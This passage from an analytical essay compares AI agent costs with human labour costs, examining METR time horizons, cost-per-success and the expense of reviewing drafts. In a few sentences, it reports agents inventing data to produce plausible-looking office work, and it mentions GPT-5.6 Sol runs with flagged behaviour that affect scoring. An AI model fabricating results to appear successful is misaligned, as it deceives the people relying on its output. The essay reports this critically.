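Its third calculation imposed a spending cap. The "affordable" horizon is the longest task that the agent has at least a 50% chance of completing for less than a set fraction of the human price. If an agent completes 60% of two-hour tasks and 90% of those successes cost less than the cap, the combined chance is 54%, so two-hour tasks count as affordable. Since 2024 this horizon has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the cap was 1/4 of the human price, 1/32 of it, or there was no cap. When the required chance was 80% instead of 50%, the horizon doubled every 2.8 to 3.1 months.

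### Budget limits and actual spending

The two analyses disagree so much partly because Ord divides a spending limit, rather than the typical cost of a task, by a horizon. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but reaching a horizon in that range under Ord's method requires a limit of more than $10 per task.

The reply attributes the difference to how METR fits its curves. The horizon comes from a curve fitted to all the tasks, so a success on an eight-hour task also raises it. As the limit rose above $10, most of the growth in GPT-5's horizon came from successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours that had been too expensive under lower limits. The limit must therefore be high enough to pay for these long tasks, but the calculation divides it by a horizon of perhaps an hour and a half.

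An invented agent shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose it spends exactly $1 per human-hour on every task it can do, so its cost ratio on those tasks is always 1/120. With no limit, it has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope β of 0.8. The tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from very short to very long, and the analyst counts any run that reaches the limit as a failure and refits the curve with the same slope. A limit of B dollars turns every success on a task longer than B hours into a failure, and the fitted horizon in hours is

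h(B) = 2 × (1 + (2/B)^0.8)^(−1/0.8).

| Limit per task | Fitted 50% horizon | Limit ÷ horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 34 minutes | $1.76 an hour |
| $4 | 68 minutes | $3.53 an hour |
| $16 | 97 minutes | $9.94 an hour |
| $64 | 111 minutes | $34.50 an hour |

The agent's real rate is $1 an hour throughout. Between the first row and the third, the horizon grows 2.8-fold and the apparent hourly cost rises 5.6-fold. On METR's chart, GPT-5's horizon grew 2.7-fold while its apparent cost rose ninefold, so this effect could account for much of the rise, though not necessarily all.

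The same method would overstate the cost of human work. Kwa and colleagues paid participants for up to eight hours per task, or $960 at $120 an hour, and calculated a human horizon of 98 minutes. Dividing $960 by 98 minutes gives about $590 an hour. The chart avoids this by basing the human line on wages rather than on what people achieved under a spending limit, so the human and agent lines measure different things.

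The reply's criticism is therefore correct. On its updated data, Ord's method overstates the hourly cost of successful tasks near the horizon by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. The sweet-spot figures are probably less inflated, as in the first row of the table. Ord's figures do still show something narrower: how high a customer must set the limit to get a given horizon.

### Weak points in both analyses

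Ord was puzzled that OpenAI's models looked so expensive, and noted that METR had estimated their prices from those of an earlier model, o1. A later METR chart, which used tokens instead of dollars, showed a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others. A wrong price shifts a model's whole curve sideways, so it could make o3 wrongly look more expensive than a person. But it cannot explain why GPT-5's apparent hourly cost rises ninefold, because it changes the cost at both ends of the curve by the same factor.

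METR also made the chart by truncating runs that had large budgets. An agent told to work within a small budget might reach a 45-minute horizon for less than $10, which would make the true rise steeper, or a two-hour horizon for less than $240, which would make it gentler. Some curves jump at the very end because the model waited until then to submit its answer, so part of the plateau before the jump is an artifact.

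The reply's weakness is that it counts mainly successes. Suppose a person charges $240 for each of a set of two-hour tasks. An agent completes half of them for $7 each, and could complete the others for $500 each but gives up after spending $50. The median cost of its successes is 3% of the human price. If it could spend enough to finish every task, it would average about $254 per task, slightly more than the person. The reply concedes that such selection probably explains why the ratio fell as tasks got longer. Including the cost of failed runs raised the ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but made little difference for most models. However, the cost of a failed run doesn't show what a success would have cost.

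The capped horizons are better evidence about the trend from model to model, because they count both failures and overspending against the agent. If newer models had achieved longer horizons only by spending more per human-hour, a tight cap would have slowed the trend, but it did not. Strict caps excluded some models altogether, so the trend describes only the remaining models.

Neither analysis shows that an agent's cost ratio is the same at every score or task length. Ord's rising hourly costs are largely a product of the method, and the reply's flat ratios leave out tasks the agent never finished. The better estimate of current agents' cost ratio when they succeed is 3%.

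### One agent, three answers

A failure of the single rescaling can change a cost ratio from very favourable to useless without any dispute about the data. Suppose a company wants a program to run faster, and each 1% reduction in running time costs $1,000 of an engineer's work. An agent that spends x dollars achieves a reduction, in percent, of

5x/(x + 200),

so it makes quick progress at first but can never quite reach 5%.

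| Target reduction | Engineer's cost | Agent's cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,000 | $50 | 0.05 |
| 3% | $3,000 | $300 | 0.1 |
| 4% | $4,000 | $800 | 0.2 |
| 4.8% | $4,800 | $4,800 | 1 |
| 5% or more | $5,000 or more | impossible | infinite |

The cost ratio depends on the chosen performance target. The agent is 20 times cheaper than an engineer at one target, costs the same at another, and can't reach a third however much is spent.

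Something similar may happen when a buyer can choose between AI models. On a set of long AI research tasks, *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports a best-of-three score of 0.790 for Claude Opus 4.7 at $89.90 per task, and 0.772 for GPT-5.5 at $16.50. The higher score costs more than five times as much for a gain of 0.018 points. Unless human costs also rise about fivefold for that gain, the ratio of AI to human costs is much worse for a buyer who needs the higher score. Nobody has measured the human costs, so we don't know how much worse it is.

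Some published ratios compare costs at different scores. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) had 48 human workers and four agent systems attempt 16 office tasks, such as analysing stock data and designing a company logo. The agents cost 90.4–96.2% less, which is an agent-to-human cost ratio of about 0.04 to 0.10. But their work was worse, and they sometimes invented data to produce a plausible result. The ratio at the quality the human workers achieved must be higher, and it might be infinite, since the agents might not reach that quality at any cost.

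### Failed attempts

When a task can only be passed or failed, the simplest way to include failures is to use the cost per success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, which is infinite for an agent that never succeeds.

Erol and colleagues also calculate what a buyer would pay by choosing the cheapest model or human expert for each problem. Four of their six benchmarks, including a set of graduate-level science questions and a mathematics contest, had at least one problem that no tested model solved. The average cost of answering every problem with models alone was therefore infinite on those benchmarks, even though models were much cheaper than experts on many of the problems. The models were from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones would probably leave fewer problems unsolved, but a single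 unsolved problem still makes the average infinite.

Two of the assumptions behind cost per success strongly affect the comparison with people. One is that experts almost always succeed. On METR's fitted human curve, they succeed at 29% of eight-hour tasks, so at $960 per attempt, each success costs about $3,300. Assuming that experts always succeed would make the ratio of agent cost to human cost more than three times too high for these tasks.

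The other assumption is that attempts are independent, which favours the agent. METR's agents tend to pass or fail the same task every time, so retries often don't help. Suppose an agent at its 50% horizon costs 3% of the human price per attempt, whether or not it succeeds. If retries are independent, a success takes two attempts on average and costs 6% of the human price. If the agent always fails on the same half of the tasks, a firm has to pay people to do that half, and the whole set costs 3% + 50% = 53% of the human price. Both figures assume that the firm can spot failures for free.

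Requiring reliability can even change which model is cheaper. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims. It divided each model's total bill by its number of successful runs and, separately, by the number of tasks it completed all 20 times.

| Model | Cost per successful run | Cost per task completed 20 times out of 20 |
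|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.127 | $9.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.131 | $6.80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.291 | $7.45 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $0.475 | $13.30 |
| Grok 4.3 | $0.439 | none completed |

Astra costs more than twice as much as Sol per successful run but 24% less per reliable task. Cost per successful run is the relevant figure for a buyer who can cheaply undo a bad refund; otherwise, cost per reliable task is. Cost per reliable task is the cost of the whole experiment divided by the number of tasks that passed, so it can be used for ranking but not for pricing future work.

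### The cost of checking

Measuring cost per success assumes that someone can tell which attempts succeeded. Erol and colleagues illustrate the problem by telling a small model to guess at random on the multiple-choice science questions. It gets about a quarter right, at a calculated cost of $0.0002 per problem, compared with $8.07 for the best genuine approach. If checking an answer costs $5, the guesser's true cost per success is about $20, almost all of it for checking.

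Checking matters even for models that do good work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals compare AI and human work on 220 tasks from 44 occupations, without telling them which was which. They then modelled an expert who asks the AI for a draft, reviews it, and redoes the task if the draft isn't good enough. If m is the model's cost, r the cost of review, H the cost of the expert's own work and w the chance that the draft passes, the cost ratio is

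(m + r)/H + (1 − w).

If an expert keeps requesting new drafts until one passes, the cost ratio is instead (m + r)/(wH). Patwardhan and colleagues report how many times cheaper the AI is, so the table gives the inverse of their figures.

| Model | Drafts that passed | Ratio, model cost only | Ratio, one draft then redo | Ratio, repeated drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.0002 | 1.11 | 1.89 |
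| o4-mini | 29.1% | 0.0008 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 0.002 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 0.002 | 0.85 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o is the cheapest model before review and the most expensive after it. For GPT-5, the apparent saving shrinks from more than 99% to between 15% and 39%.

The cost ratio depends on the target here too. A draft passed only if the graders preferred it to the expert's own work. When other experts re-examined the GPT-5 drafts that had lost, they most often judged them acceptable but weaker, and only about 29% of the time rated them bad or catastrophic. If all the other drafts were good enough to use, at most 18% of all drafts would need redoing, and the ratio for one draft would fall from 0.85 to about 0.4.

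The ratio could not fall much further without faster review. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) points out that experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and graders took 109 minutes to assess one. If reviewing a draft takes as long as grading it, GPT-5 can make the work at most 3.6 times faster, even if every draft is perfect. OpenAI's GDPval announcement included only the models' own time and cost in its estimate that they were roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts.

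People can skip the review, but then they have to fix the mistakes. In an earlier experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants attempted a task that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 was bad at it. Those with GPT-4 and some training in its use took 26.2 minutes and were wrong 40% of the time, while those without it took 37.7 minutes and were wrong 15.5% of the time. The ratio of the two times is 0.70, but it rises to 1.07 if each wrong answer takes an hour to fix. Lijo calculates that the AI saved time overall only if fixing a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes.

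Lijo also works out when review stops being worthwhile. Suppose checking a draft takes 5 minutes on average, repairing an error takes 10, and missing one wastes 600. Checking saves time on average if more than 0.85% of drafts contain an error, since 5/(600 − 10) = 0.0085. To be 95% confident that a model's error rate is below that, a firm would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. Until then, the cost ratio should include the cost of review.

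Software can do some of the checking, but someone has to write it. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes agents that repair circuit simulations using little electricity. The largest cost was the unmetered labour of writing and calibrating a verification script for each new type of task. If a script costs $2,000, and each task costs $5 with the agent or $100 with an engineer, the agent-to-engineer cost ratio is 2.05 for a batch of ten similar tasks and 0.07 for a batch of a thousand. The ratio therefore depends on the amount of similar work as well as on how well the agent does it.

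### What to report instead

When no single factor relates the two curves, an analyst can report the cost ratio at several scores, convert the comparison into dollars, or publish both curves in full. The program-speed example shows how these options differ and how each would change if the engineer's true cost were $2,000 per 1% instead of $1,000. An error of that size would be easy to make when nobody has logged the human hours.

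| Summary | Engineer at $1,000 per 1% | Engineer at $2,000 per 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost ratio at a 1% reduction | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Cost ratio at a 4% reduction | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Human cost of what the agent does for $800 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Largest saving | $3,200 | about $7,400 |
| Expenditure horizon | $4,800 | $9,800 |
| Agent's ceiling | 5% | 5% |

The largest saving is the most money the agent can save before it becomes better to switch to a person. METR defines it as the maximum, over all agent budgets x, of

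s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x,

where s_H⁻¹ gives the human cost of a score. The maximum comes where a buyer should switch workers, as in the apple-picking model. In this example that is at a budget of $800, when the agent has achieved a 4% reduction that would have cost $4,000 by hand.

This figure is useful to a buyer who can use both workers. Suppose the company wants a 10% reduction, and the engineer's later work costs the same whether or not the agent went first. The agent does the first 4% for $800, and the engineer does the other 6% for $6,000. The total is $6,800 instead of $10,000, so the company saves 32% by using an agent that is 20 times cheaper at the easiest target.

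METR thinks the largest saving reflects an agent's economic value somewhat better than the expenditure horizon does, but finds the horizon easier to describe and estimate. The two measures are similar for an agent that progresses quickly and then stops almost completely. Unlike the horizon, cost ratios still work once an agent outperforms humans at every budget.

A list of ratios also keeps its pattern when the human cost is wrong, as in the NanoGPT study. The largest saving here, by contrast, grows by a factor of 2.3 when the human cost doubles. For most purposes, the best short summary is therefore the ratio at three or more scores and the agent's ceiling. A buyer with one fixed standard needs only the ratio at that standard. The full curves are better than any summary because readers can calculate any figure they need from them, but few studies can afford to measure them.

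### When agents undercut people

Under a single rescaling, an agent would become cheaper than people on every target at the same time. If it cost twice as much as a person, halving its price would make it competitive on both easy and hard work. A forecaster could predict when this would happen from only today's cost ratio and how fast prices are falling.

If the curves don't differ by a single rescaling, falling prices matter much less near an agent's ceiling. In the program-speed example, halving the agent's price raises the target at which it costs the same as an engineer from 4.8% to 4.9%. Raising the agent's ceiling from 5% to 6%, with the price unchanged, raises that target to 5.8%. Forecasts for difficult work should therefore depend more on agents' ceilings than on token prices.

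Forecasts also need to distinguish the cost of a fixed level of performance from the cost of the best available performance. Erol and colleagues found that the cost of solving hard mathematical problems halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. But METR cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the best available performance keeps getting more expensive even as any given level gets cheaper. The ratio may therefore not fall at all for someone who always wants the best, even if someone who wants last year's quality can expect it to fall quickly.

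Ord's forecast that practical use will lag behind METR's trend depends on hourly costs that are probably much too high. Even at face value, those costs imply only a short delay so far. GPT-5 reached a two-hour horizon at the human price and a 45-minute horizon at about a ninth of that price. The difference is 1.4 doublings, or between four and five months if cost-capped horizons double every 3.0 to 3.3 months. The delay would matter only if it kept growing, and the cost-capped horizons show no sign of that. As Greenblatt proposes, each new model should be compared with its predecessor at the same fraction of the human cost.

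The newest models are hard to place on such a trend. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours if attempts with flagged behaviour counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these estimates reliable. At $120 an hour, a person would charge about $1,400, about $8,500, or more than $32,000 for tasks of these lengths, so a cost ratio "at the horizon" could refer to very different jobs.

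The reply to Ord concludes that cost is not a further obstacle, and that agents will automate work at roughly the time METR's horizons suggest. This is plausible for tasks that software can check cheaply, such as making a program pass its tests, because a failed attempt at 3% of the human price is a small loss. It is much less plausible where a professional has to read every draft. On the GDPval tasks, GPT-5's cost was about 0.2% of the expert's. Even if the model were free, the cost ratio for one draft followed by a redo would stay at about 0.85, because nearly all of that cost is the experts' time.
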